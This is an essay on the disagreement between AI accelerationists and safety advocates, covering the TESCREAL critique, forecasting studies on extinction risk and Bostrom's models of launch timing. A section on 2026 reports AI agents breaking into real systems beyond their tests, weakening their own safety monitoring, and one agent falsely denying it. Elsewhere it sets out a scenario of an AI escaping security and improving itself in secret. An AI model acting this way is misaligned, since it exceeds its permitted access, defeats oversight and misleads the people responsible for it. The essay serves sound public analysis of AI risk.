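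The founders seem to hold an ordinary moral belief beneath their arguments from physics. They want to spread "the light of consciousness" to the stars, and Verdon and a colleague have written that its loss from the universe would be the worst possible outcome. Bostrom would agree, since he counts the replacement of people by machines without consciousness as an existential catastrophe. The founders answer that nobody needs to worry about such "zombie" intelligences because conscious ones will have a thermodynamic and evolutionary advantage. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a commentary on their ideas, includes the remark that this looks like "one central crux". That seems right, because a theory that can't predict whether a planet will have life can hardly guarantee that the planet's most successful minds will be conscious.

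### The TESCREAL thesis

The similarities between Verdon's and Bostrom's hopes are good evidence for part of the TESCREAL thesis, which Gebru and Torres set out at length in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are versions of the hope that technology will take people beyond their present biology. Torres says they belonged to this movement for ten years before turning against it.

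Gebru and Torres make a historical claim and a logical one, and the evidence for the two differs.

Gebru and Torres trace transhumanism to twentieth-century eugenicists and connect the other six ideologies to transhumanism. They also find the same people and the same billionaires in several of the movements, along with an old preoccupation with IQ. According to Jaiswal (2025), whose summary is also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they drew on texts by the movements' leading figures, reporting on who funded whom, and histories of eugenics. DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, says on its own page titled *The TESCREAL Bundle* that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists remain widespread in the effort to build human-level AI. *Whose Safety?* (2026) extends this criticism to AI safety, arguing that the humanity these movements promise to liberate leaves out Black and other marginalised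 people.

Much of the genealogy is sound. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society. On the accelerationist side, Verdon named his company Extropic after the Extropians, and says e/acc has "pinches of cosmism". As Torres noted in *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century* (2023), Andreessen's Twitter profile included the word "TESCREAList" for a while, though Andreessen may have been teasing his critics.

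But an idea's origins don't settle whether it is true. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also gave statistics the concept of regression, and people can use it without sharing his politics. If people planning the future hold such prejudices today, that is a better reason for concern, because it could affect whom their plans would serve. Evidence about particular leaders can support that charge against them, but not against everyone who works on AI safety. Some critics on the left add that each of these philosophies has a progressive wing, which the label leaves out.

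The logical claim is that the seven ideologies form a single worldview, so that anyone in the race to build AI, or in the effort to make it safe, is working towards the same cosmic goal. Gebru and Torres (2024) wrote that the ideologies drive the race even though not everyone in it subscribes to them. Torres (2026) goes further in *The Media Is Failing Us*, writing that every major company racing to build superintelligence "directly emerged" from the TESCREAL movement. That description fits Anthropic better than Meta, which was a social media company long before it competed in AI.

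*AI Safety, Explained*, which Torres published in September 2026, presents a harder challenge to safety advocates. Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and Torres interprets that potential as a universe full of digital "posthumans". Preventing an existential catastrophe would then mean creating that universe, and "aligned" AI would mean AI that does so. On this reading, even a successful safety movement would lead to the end of the human species as it now exists.

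Torres is right that, under Bostrom's definition, it could count as a catastrophe if people survived comfortably for a million years but never developed advanced technology. But the definition covers either extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and a person can work to prevent extinction without caring about that potential. Oldenburg and Papyshev find that safety and human survival are the foremost values in MIRI's *The Problem*.

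### Brennan's reply

*The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the best-known reply to the thesis, concedes more of it than the title suggests. Brennan lists beliefs that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share: that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to determine its course, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Outsiders need a name for these shared beliefs, just as a medieval peasant shown American politics would need a name for what Republicans and Democrats have in common, such as their agreement about voting and free speech.

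Brennan objects that Torres then treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding them all. Shared origins and conversations don't show what a particular person believes. Some effective altruists accept the case for worrying about AI but not transhumanism. Others accept that case but deny that a larger population of worse-off people could be better than a smaller, happier one. Some work on preventing engineered pandemics and give a fifth of their salaries to buy malaria nets. Many people who build AI have never heard of any of the seven ideologies.

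Even so, the thesis is still useful as a description of a social circle, because a label like "liberal democracy" can be useful even if it fits few cases exactly. But it doesn't justify deducing someone's aims from their job or their friends, which is how Torres uses it when explaining what AI safety is really for.

Brennan also thinks the far future matters less in these people's reasoning than Torres supposes. Hardly anyone devotes their life to a one-in-a-billion chance of saving trillions of digital minds, and philosophers in the movement generally treat arguments from tiny probabilities as paradoxes to solve rather than instructions to follow. People who worry about AI mostly expect it soon. Whether someone worries more about AI or climate change depends on whether they think AI might kill everyone within thirty years, and in Brennan's view "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it."

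A person who puts the risk from AI at 10% has a reason to act whether or not they care about the far future. But how many years of medical progress they would give up to lower that risk to 9% depends on whether future people count, as Bostrom's two calculations show.

### Who needs the premise

More people believe in a vast future than base their arguments about AI on it. Bostrom, MacAskill and Verdon do both. Yudkowsky believes in it too, and Torres quotes his hope for a "glorious transhumanist future". But Yudkowsky and MIRI argue to the public that superintelligence would kill everyone now alive, and that argument would be just as strong if humanity had only another century ahead of it.

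Andreessen's position is similar. In his manifesto, he looks forward to 50 billion people on Earth and more on other planets, but his accusation of murder is about patients and crash victims whom AI could save in the coming years. LeCun's and Sacks's arguments against alarm about AI don't depend on people settling other planets.

Some people share nearly all of the accelerationist vision and still fear AI. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days in November 2023, calls himself a doomer who is "basically e/acc on literally everything" except building human-level AI. When someone asked online for a version of e/acc that left out nuclear weapons, bioweapons and AI-enabled warfare, Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that it was already called "doomer". Truthdig treats such remarks as proof of a "family dispute", which is a fair description in the case of Shear and Bensinger. They want the same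 future as Verdon but think building superintelligence now is the most likely way to lose it.

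## Where they disagree about facts and forecasts

Shear and Verdon hope for the same future, so they disagree mostly about what a superintelligence would do to the people who built it. Two teams of researchers have tried to find out how much of the wider dispute about extinction also comes from different predictions. One analyzed arguments that people had already made in public. The other brought opponents together for two months and paid them to look for evidence that would change their minds.

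### What the arguments turn on

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed nearly every episode of Lex Fridman's podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The episodes are interviews, often two or three hours long, and guests have included LeCun, Andreessen, Yudkowsky and Altman. Language models first summarised what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects. Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, then separately broke each summary into conclusions and the premises behind them. A third, GPT-4.1, compared both breakdowns with the source and produced the final version.

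The models labeled each premise as factual (what is or was the case), forecast (what will be), causal (what leads to what), evaluative (what is good or bad), or definitional (what a word covers). They also added premises that a speaker had left unstated but the argument needed. About three-quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one of these added premises.

The result was 1,943 conclusions about AI, of which 209 concerned existential risk (87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral). Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one, then dropped the 40 pairs in which both came from the same person, leaving 9,182. The models judged 7,526 of these pairs (82%) to be contradictory, meaning that one speaker could not consistently hold both conclusions. The same test found contradictions in 37% of pairs about jobs and 26% of pairs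 about AI and human relationships.

For each contradictory pair, the models searched for claims that clashed on the same point. They labeled a clash a "root" if it would remain after the speakers settled their other differences.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% |
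| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions account for the small remainder. The last column shows what to expect if people were equally likely to disagree about any premise, whatever its kind. The guests talked about facts more than anything else, but they disagreed about facts only half as often as expected and about forecasts more than twice as often as expected.

One of the worked examples compares LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody will ever be able to guarantee control of a superintelligence. LeCun argues that AI will improve in small steps, reaching the level of a cat first, so engineers can add guardrails as they go. He expects many organisations to build AI, so people can use good systems against any that go rogue. He also says people have found countermeasures to new technologies throughout history. He concludes that the catastrophic risks are overstated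 and manageable.

Yampolskiy compares permanently safe AI to a perpetual motion machine because, he argues, the most complex software ever written would have to run without a bug for a century or more, while rewriting itself and dealing with malicious people. The models supplied a premise he leaves unstated, that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. He adds that extinction, unlike an ordinary security failure, allows no second chance.

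The models found seven clashes between the two men and traced them to three roots:

- **A forecast:** whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up.
- **A causal claim:** whether good AI systems could undo the damage done by rogue ones.
- **A factual claim:** whether the history of countermeasures applies to a disaster that nobody survives.

The other four clashes all depend on the forecast. They include whether engineers can build obedience into AI, and whether a jet engine, which became safer as it improved, is a fairer comparison than a perpetual motion machine. The causal and factual roots are one disagreement, because Yampolskiy's premise in both is that there is no second chance. Neither man thinks extinction would be acceptable.

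A second comparison, between Andreessen and Yudkowsky, is closer to the split between accelerationists and safety advocates, and it had a different result. Andreessen says that predictions of doom are untestable and contradictory, since they involve an AI capable enough to destroy the world but limited enough for a bug or a blindly followed rule to derail it. Yudkowsky describes a specific sequence in which a system finds security holes, moves to computers that nobody is watching closely, and improves itself there until it can kill everyone. Koçak and colleagues conclude that the two men disagree partly about what kind of claim should count as evidence, and more data alone would not settle that.

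The figures come from one podcast, whose host chooses the guests, and not all the optimists are accelerationists. The models classified the roboticist Sergey Levine as an optimist about extinction because he thinks current risks come from unreliable systems and human misuse rather than from AI being too capable. He could hold that view and still favour strict regulation. Two doctoral students checked a sample of 200 extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but their check didn't cover the models' later classifications of who disagreed with whom and why, which the shares in the table depend on.

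The low figure for values needs the most caution. The speakers left 42.5% of their evaluative premises unstated, and the models could recover a premise only if an argument needed it. Someone who would accept a 5% risk of extinction in return for a cure for ageing has no reason to say so while arguing that the risk is tiny. The study is therefore good evidence that people who argue about whether AI will kill everyone are mostly arguing about how the world works, but much weaker evidence that they would want the same policy if they agreed on the odds.

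### Two months of arguing

Values are more likely to surface when opponents talk to each other. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and test predictions, ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full results, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

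There were 22 participants. Nine of the eleven "sceptics" were superforecasters, people with unusually good records on short-range questions, and the other two were experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. FRI began recruiting this group from names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people left or a world economy below $1 trillion.

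The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum and in video calls, where each had to summarise the other's position. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed this to the policy response to AI that spring, after the release of GPT-4, so the arguments account for only part of this small shift.

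Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this, since each group could list most of the other's best arguments. The sceptics' median forecast was a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, slightly higher than the concerned group's 88%. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put a 30% chance on AI causing extinction, halving the population or making human life very bad, and the concerned group put it at 40%. The groups differed most about timing. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

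The participants also proposed about 250 possible cruxes, and FRI had them make forecasts on the most promising. It ranked these by how much each person expected the answer to change their estimate of the risk of catastrophe, taking into account how likely each answer was. Suppose someone puts that risk at 20% and thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If they would raise their estimate to 28% if that happened, they must lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't, because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%.

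The same arithmetic shows why sceptics can't expect the answer to any question to change their estimate much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that they will later raise it to 1%.

| Question (to be answered by 2030) | Chance of "yes": concerned, sceptics | Risk by 2100 if "yes": concerned, sceptics | Risk by 2100 if "no": concerned, sceptics |
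|---|---|---|---|
| Will METR or a similar group find that AI can replicate itself and avoid shutdown? | 25%, 1% | 25%, 1% | 22.8%, 0.10% |
| Will respected alignment researchers change their minds about the risk? | 20%, 3% | 6%, 0.10% | 32.4%, 0.10% |
| Will superforecasters change their minds about the risk? | 30%, 5% | 28%, 1% | 16.7%, 0.02% |
| Will major powers go to war? | 11.5%, 2% | 40%, 0.20% | 18.9%, 0.12% |
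| Will AI solve novel mathematical problems? | 10%, 20% | 20%, 0.12% | 23.8%, 0.10% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the arithmetic in the rows isn't exact. The question about METR, the evaluation group, did the most to bring the two sides together, but its answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

Of all the questions, the most informative for the sceptics was whether other superforecasters would change their minds. For the concerned group, the most informative question due by 2030 was whether alignment researchers would change theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think that participants probably expected these peers to change their minds only for a good reason. These results may also mean that each group would wait for its own experts before taking the other side's evidence seriously. Several familiar topics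 did not matter. For example, whether American growth would average more than 4% a year made no difference to the median person in either group.

### The questions with answers

AI has since answered the question in the last row. Besides disproving the Erdős conjecture, it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits the proof to Claude and Levent Alpoge. Both groups had thought such progress unlikely by 2030, the concerned group more so than the sceptics. But neither had expected it to change their estimates of the risk much. According to their own 2023 forecasts, the sceptics should now put the risk at about 0.12%, and the concerned group's estimate should be slightly lower than it would otherwise have been.

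FRI's earlier tournament, which supplied the sceptics for this project, is a broader test. Its superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts expected 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, the superforecasters gave an average chance of 9.7% to the AI advances that later took place, and the experts gave 24.6%.

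This is a good reason to trust superforecasters less on how fast AI will improve. It is a weaker reason to distrust their low estimates of extinction risk, because those estimates mostly didn't depend on AI staying weak. The sceptics thought killing everyone is hard and that there isn't enough evidence that AI would want to. The crux about METR is still open, because no incident so far has shown an AI system that could replicate itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown on its own.

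Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about who had the burden of proof. The concerned group had put more trust in arguments with several theoretical steps, and the sceptics had doubted that such arguments can predict much. One reader thought this was unavoidable, because only people who predict continuity can rely on the historical record, and anyone predicting a break from it needs a theory. Another agreed but said this didn't help the concerned group, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong even when there is a good reason to make them. Both points are fair, but the lack of precedent would also have been a good argument in 1938 against predicting nuclear weapons.

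The study was small, and its sceptics, like many of the podcast's optimists, weren't accelerationists. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing most of humanity should get the same policy response as a 25% chance. Another said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Someone with those views could vote for the same laws as a safety advocate.

### What AI agents did in 2026

Three years later, both sides had real incidents to argue about. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had repeatedly done things nobody had asked them to do. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

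Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In October, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that OpenAI agents had twice treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one agent then falsely denied it.

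Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, takes the Medicare breach as evidence that the real danger from AI is mundane, and argues that AI companies make it worse by fixating on "a coming machine god". In an interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, Kaplan discusses the incidents and rejects the doomers' view. Safety advocates can reply that the incidents are early and fairly harmless examples of what they predicted.

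FRI had anticipated this difficulty. When forecasters consider whether an AI will resist being shut down, those who expect dangerous AI may imagine a system defying a powerful government, while those who don't may imagine something that only technically counts as resistance. Both groups could say that the same incident was what they had expected, so it matters which claims the incidents test.

### Sudden or gradual progress

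Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, is one of the best-known sceptics about AI doom, but he isn't an accelerationist. Robbins (2026) points out in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* that Pinker and Scott Alexander agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

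Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still. He expects progress to level off eventually, but says nobody has given a good reason why it should stop just below the human level. He adds that the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in those skills, which is hard to explain if each skill needs its own mechanism. He also reminds Pinker that in 2023, when chatbots couldn't work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, Pinker doubted that they would "improve exponentially".

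Alexander makes the stronger case about whether AI will keep improving, but that doesn't settle how suddenly it will improve. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates the direction AI is heading from the speed and scale of the change, and Pinker's point about experiments is mainly about speed. An AI system might design a thousand drugs in an afternoon, but people would still have to wait for the trials. Alexander's most impressive example, an OpenAI model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, comes from mathematics, which doesn't require experiments. AI research falls in between, because it needs experiments but many of them can be run on computers.

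Some safety advocates are unsure how soon superintelligent AI will arrive. In *AI #195*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but also that they might not.

The incidents test LeCun's argument that gradual progress gives engineers time to add guardrails, though they don't measure how fast AI is improving. The companies found the failures, published them and changed some of their practices, as he would expect. But some of the world's best-funded AI developers had not used their time well enough to contain systems far weaker than a superintelligence. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, suspects that safety discussions pay too much attention to a runaway loop of self-improvement. The incidents give him some support, since they all happened without such a loop.

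### Whether people get a second chance

Gradual progress is reassuring only if people can recover from the failures along the way. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) begins with the passage of *AI 2027* in which a superintelligence infects almost everyone with biological weapons and then hunts the survivors with drones, under the heading "Really? Really?" There is a serious argument behind his incredulity, which FRI's sceptics made at more length. They argued that human extinction by 2100 would require many things to go wrong in a short time, and that some people live in very remote places.

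The concerned group answered that survival requires many things to go right. Developers must solve a hard technical problem, companies must resist pressure to cut corners, and governments must cooperate. One of FRI's readers noticed that the sceptics left this argument out of their summary of the concerned group's views, although they summarised most of the group's other arguments well.

The choice between these ways of counting has a large effect on the estimated risk. If extinction requires five independent failures, each with a 50% chance, the risk is about 3%. If survival requires five independent successes, each with a 90% chance, the risk is about 41%. Both sets of numbers are invented, but neither looks unreasonable by itself. The steps also aren't independent, because a superintelligence that could get past one obstacle would probably be good at getting past others.

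The argument about remote survivors explains only a little of the gap. When FRI asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median rose to 1% and the concerned group's to 32%. Pinker, quoted by Robbins, dismisses such estimates as "moods with decimal points". The sceptics' final answers on existential catastrophe ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, a 20,000-fold difference, so his complaint applies to low estimates as well as high ones.

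People recovered from every incident of 2026. This is weak evidence for the sceptics, because the safety camp also expects companies to recover from every failure until AI is capable enough to stop them. The long delay in the Medicare case is more informative, because nobody can respond to a failure they don't know about. The best evidence against LeCun would be a failure that competent people tried to stop and couldn't.

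Even deadly AI disasters might not bring the two sides closer. FRI asked about "escalating warning shots", two AI disasters, the second deadlier than the first. When participants spent about an hour on the question, such disasters would raise the sceptics' median estimate from 0.1% to 1.3%, while the concerned group's would be 17% with the disasters and 23% without them. Some of the concerned group may have thought that a disaster would make governments act. In a ten-minute version of the question, however, their estimate rose to 37%.

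### Designed or grown

Much of this disagreement depends on where an AI system's behaviour comes from. Koçak and colleagues grouped all the arguments about extinction by their causal reasoning and found that the main division was between "design" and "emergence". The most common pessimistic argument, made by 12 speakers, was that a superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for humans. One of the main replies was that AI has no drive to harm anyone because engineers design it, whereas evolution shaped animals.

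LeCun makes the best case that companies can choose an AI's goals by design. He says that people want to dominate one another because they descend from social animals, and that companies have no reason to build that desire into a product that they want to be obedient. MIRI replies that training doesn't let companies choose an AI's goals.

The incidents support MIRI on this point. OpenAI didn't want agents to weaken its monitoring and had no satisfying explanation for why they did, though it said the cause might be "benign" over-persistence. Anthropic found that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. The agents' behavior looks more like the stubborn goal pursuit that MIRI compared to a chess program's than like a desire to dominate, and people had given the agents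 those goals.

LeCun's partial answer is that large language models can't reliably obey built-in rules, but a different kind of AI, which he calls objective-driven, could. If he is right, the incidents are an argument against today's systems, not against AI in general. But companies are racing to improve today's systems, and his optimism depends on guardrails in a kind of AI they aren't selling yet.

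The incidents also weaken Andreessen's charge that the safety camp's claims are untestable. Yudkowsky said the critical moment would come when a system could deceive its operators or get past security. Agents have now done both on a small scale. The later steps of his story, in which a system improves itself in secret and kills everyone, remain untested.

### Attack and defence

LeCun also argues that defenders will have AI. If someone uses an AI to manipulate people, he says, those people's AI assistants will block it as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He expects new discoveries to spread quickly through the industry, so nobody will keep a decisive advantage for long. Yudkowsky replies that every security system has human weaknesses as well as technical ones, and that a sufficiently intelligent attacker needs to find only one.

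The best recent test comes from cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) reports that, while testing unreleased models, each company found weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. The companies told the American government first, withheld the details and saw no immediate threat to the public. Defenders therefore learned of the weaknesses in time to start replacing the methods, roughly as LeCun would hope.

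But they had that time because the discovery hadn't spread. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, warns that such discoveries could have "rather terrifying consequences", especially if American companies with closed models had no large lead. A criminal could use a new attack the day it became public, while banks and governments would need months or years to replace their software. In this case, quick diffusion would have helped attackers more than defenders. Defensive measures can also cause problems. In November, Mowshowitz noted another rise in cyber incidents. He reported, with some irony, that most came with assurances that no cyberattack was involved. One explanation offered was that hurried patching had crashed the system.

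Computer security may still have little to do with extinction. FRI asked how participants' estimates of extinction risk would change if a cyberattack killed or injured at least a hundred people by 2030, and the concerned group's median was 21% either way. The sceptics paid more attention to whether people would develop technologies lethal enough to cause extinction. If that looked likely by 2030, their median estimate would be 0.75%, about four times what it would be otherwise. LeCun thinks chatbots do little to help people make biological weapons, because search engines and libraries already hold the information and the work takes practical skill. Researchers can test that claim by giving some novices an AI model and others only the internet, then comparing how far each group gets with harmless laboratory work.

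## Where they disagree about what a delay costs and whose future counts

An experiment can measure how much a chatbot helps a novice in the laboratory, but how much risk to accept in return for a cure for ageing depends on people's values. Koçak and colleagues traced few disagreements to values, though values matter more once people agree about the risk.

Suppose two people agree that launching superintelligence today would carry a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that safety research lowers that chance by half a percentage point a year. The one who cares only about people now alive should want to launch at once, because more of those people would die during each year of waiting than the research could be expected to save. The one who cares equally about everyone who could ever live should want to wait for decades.

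Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* counted every future life and favoured very long delays. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) treats AI as no less dangerous but counts only people who already exist, and finds that the best delay is usually a few years at most.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

People who want to stop AI development sometimes compare it to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to heart surgery, because a patient who refuses a dangerous operation still has the disease. The disease in this analogy stands for the deaths that already happen, about 170,000 every day. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom answers that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it.

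He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he gives the average living person 40 more years, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. A person who always faced that rate would live for about 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when

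(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

A 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years, slightly more than the 40 that people would otherwise have.

This result depends mostly on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The result also depends on counting a year of life thirteen centuries from now as much as next year. If people care 3% less about each successive year, then under Bostrom's formulas 40 years are worth about 18 and 1,400 years are worth about 33. The highest acceptable risk then falls from 97% to 44%, which is still far more than most safety advocates would accept.

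### How long to wait

The choice is rarely between now and never. Safety research can lower the risk while people wait, but some of them will die before the launch. Let *P* be the chance that launching now kills everyone, *P*′ the chance a year later, and *m* the share of people who die in between. Someone alive today reaches the long life with probability 1 − *P* if the launch is now, and (1 − *m*)(1 − *P*′) if it is in a year. Waiting is therefore better when, to a close approximation,

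*P* − *P*′ > *m*(1 − *P*).

In a world of 8.3 billion people, 170,000 deaths a day come to about 0.75% of the population a year. If AI poses a 20% risk of extinction, someone who counts only people alive today would find a year's delay worthwhile only if it cut that risk by more than 0.75% of the 80% chance of survival, or 0.6 percentage points. For someone who counts an entire billion-year future, a cut of a ten-millionth of a percentage point is enough. The two can agree on every fact and still require risk reductions that differ by a factor of millions.

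Bostrom's own model makes waiting look more harmful than this illustration does because he assumes that the death rate doesn't change with age. If people have 40 years left on average, a constant death rate would be 2.5% a year, more than three times the real one. A year's delay would then have to cut a 20% risk by about 1.9 points to be worthwhile. In reality, most deaths come in old age, so the average person can have 40 years left even though few people will die this year.

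The simplification makes a large difference to short delays, so his advice to hurry is weaker than his tables suggest. If the risk starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, his formula gives a best delay of eight months. With a death rate of 0.75%, it gives about eleven years, or somewhat less if the calculation allows for today's population growing older.

He then changes the assumptions about what people value. The table shows his results for research that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

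| What people value | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life equally | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Each later year 3% less | No delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after the launch twice as much | No delay | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years less, the more they already have | No delay | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

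The last row accounts for risk aversion: most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Bostrom bases the strength of this aversion on studies in health economics. Even so, someone with these values who started from a 50% risk should launch after about eight years, when the risk is still 21%.

Long delays make sense only when the risk is very high and research is slow but still useful. If the risk starts at 50% and research halves it each year, the best delay in the basic model is about four years, because the danger soon becomes small. If research removes only 1% of that risk each year, the best delay is zero, because waiting achieves too little. With numbers close to MIRI's, a 95% risk that shrinks by 1% of itself each year, Bostrom's formula gives a delay of about 31 years (his table has 14.3, apparently by mistake). The risk would still be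 69% after that delay, and on this view people should launch anyway.

Andreessen calls delay a form of murder, counting the patients whom AI could save but leaving out the chance that AI kills them. Someone could reach the same conclusion from Bostrom's table, but only after estimating that risk at, for example, 5%.

### Moving fast, then pausing

Bostrom's practical advice comes from a more detailed model, in which safety research is most useful just after someone has built a system capable enough to launch. Researchers can then test that system, instead of only weaker ones, and use it to help with their work. Progress slows again once they have solved the easier problems.

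In one scenario, the first such system is five years away, and research removes 5% of the risk each year until it arrives. Research then removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, and 25% a year for the year after that. With a starting risk of 50%, developers should pause for 1.3 years before deploying the system. If they could also shorten the five-year wait, they should eliminate it and still pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

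Bostrom's advice gives each camp part of what it wants, but it relies on invented rates of progress and assumes that a finished system does no harm while people study it. The Claude models that broke into real computer systems in 2026 did so during tests, which is when he wants developers to take their time. He does say that the value of testing depends on whether the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

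He also lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. For example, a pause might come too early and use up the public's patience, or it might exempt the military. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, making progress more sudden when it ended, or a short pause might become permanent. He thinks a leading company that used its lead to take extra precautions would avoid many of these problems, but the current lead is only a few months. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

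If people became confident that medicine would slow ageing by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait fifty years for a much safer launch, because most people now alive would still be there to benefit. One critic complained that he treats this possibility as a side case, although it is the obvious alternative to building superintelligence soon. The complaint seems right, since someone who wants to save today's patients and also fears AI has good reason to fund research on ageing.

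### Who bears the cost

People alive today don't all have the same interest in a delay. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying this year. By the rule above, if the risk from AI is 20%, waiting a year benefits that person if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.06 percentage points. For a very ill person with a 10% chance of dying this year, the cut would have to be more than 8 points.

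Bostrom expects people who are old, sick, poor or miserable to prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. He thinks a government that gives extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice recommend, should also favour an earlier launch. He rejects the view that a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life, which would favour the young and a longer wait. His reasons are that old people mostly value continued life highly, and that a cure for ageing would remove much of what makes old age hard.

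He also allows for people caring about one another. An old woman may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, and they may want an earlier one for hers. He thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. But these wishes concern only people already alive, and many people also want their families, countries and traditions to continue after they die.

### The replies to Bostrom

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about AI risk for years, counts Bostrom among his main influences. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), he calls accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He was shocked that Bostrom, whose earlier papers helped found longtermism, would put off considering future generations until later work. He thinks writers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially if policymakers might take it literally.

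In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he wouldn't claim the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, or one voice in a "moral parliament", and that it is useful to work out the consequences of each part separately. Philosophers often do this, and he did it for the impersonal view in 2003. But he put off the impersonal analysis of timing to a later paper that he admits he may never write, so readers can't learn from this one what he would recommend overall.

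Häggström also objects that Bostrom measures well-being and ignores most of what people want. He guesses, without survey evidence, that ordinary people would think it mad to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for a life of a thousand years. If he is right, a calculation that recommends the gamble for people's own good is paternalistic. A surgeon needs the patient's consent, and Häggström thinks developers should likewise have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence.

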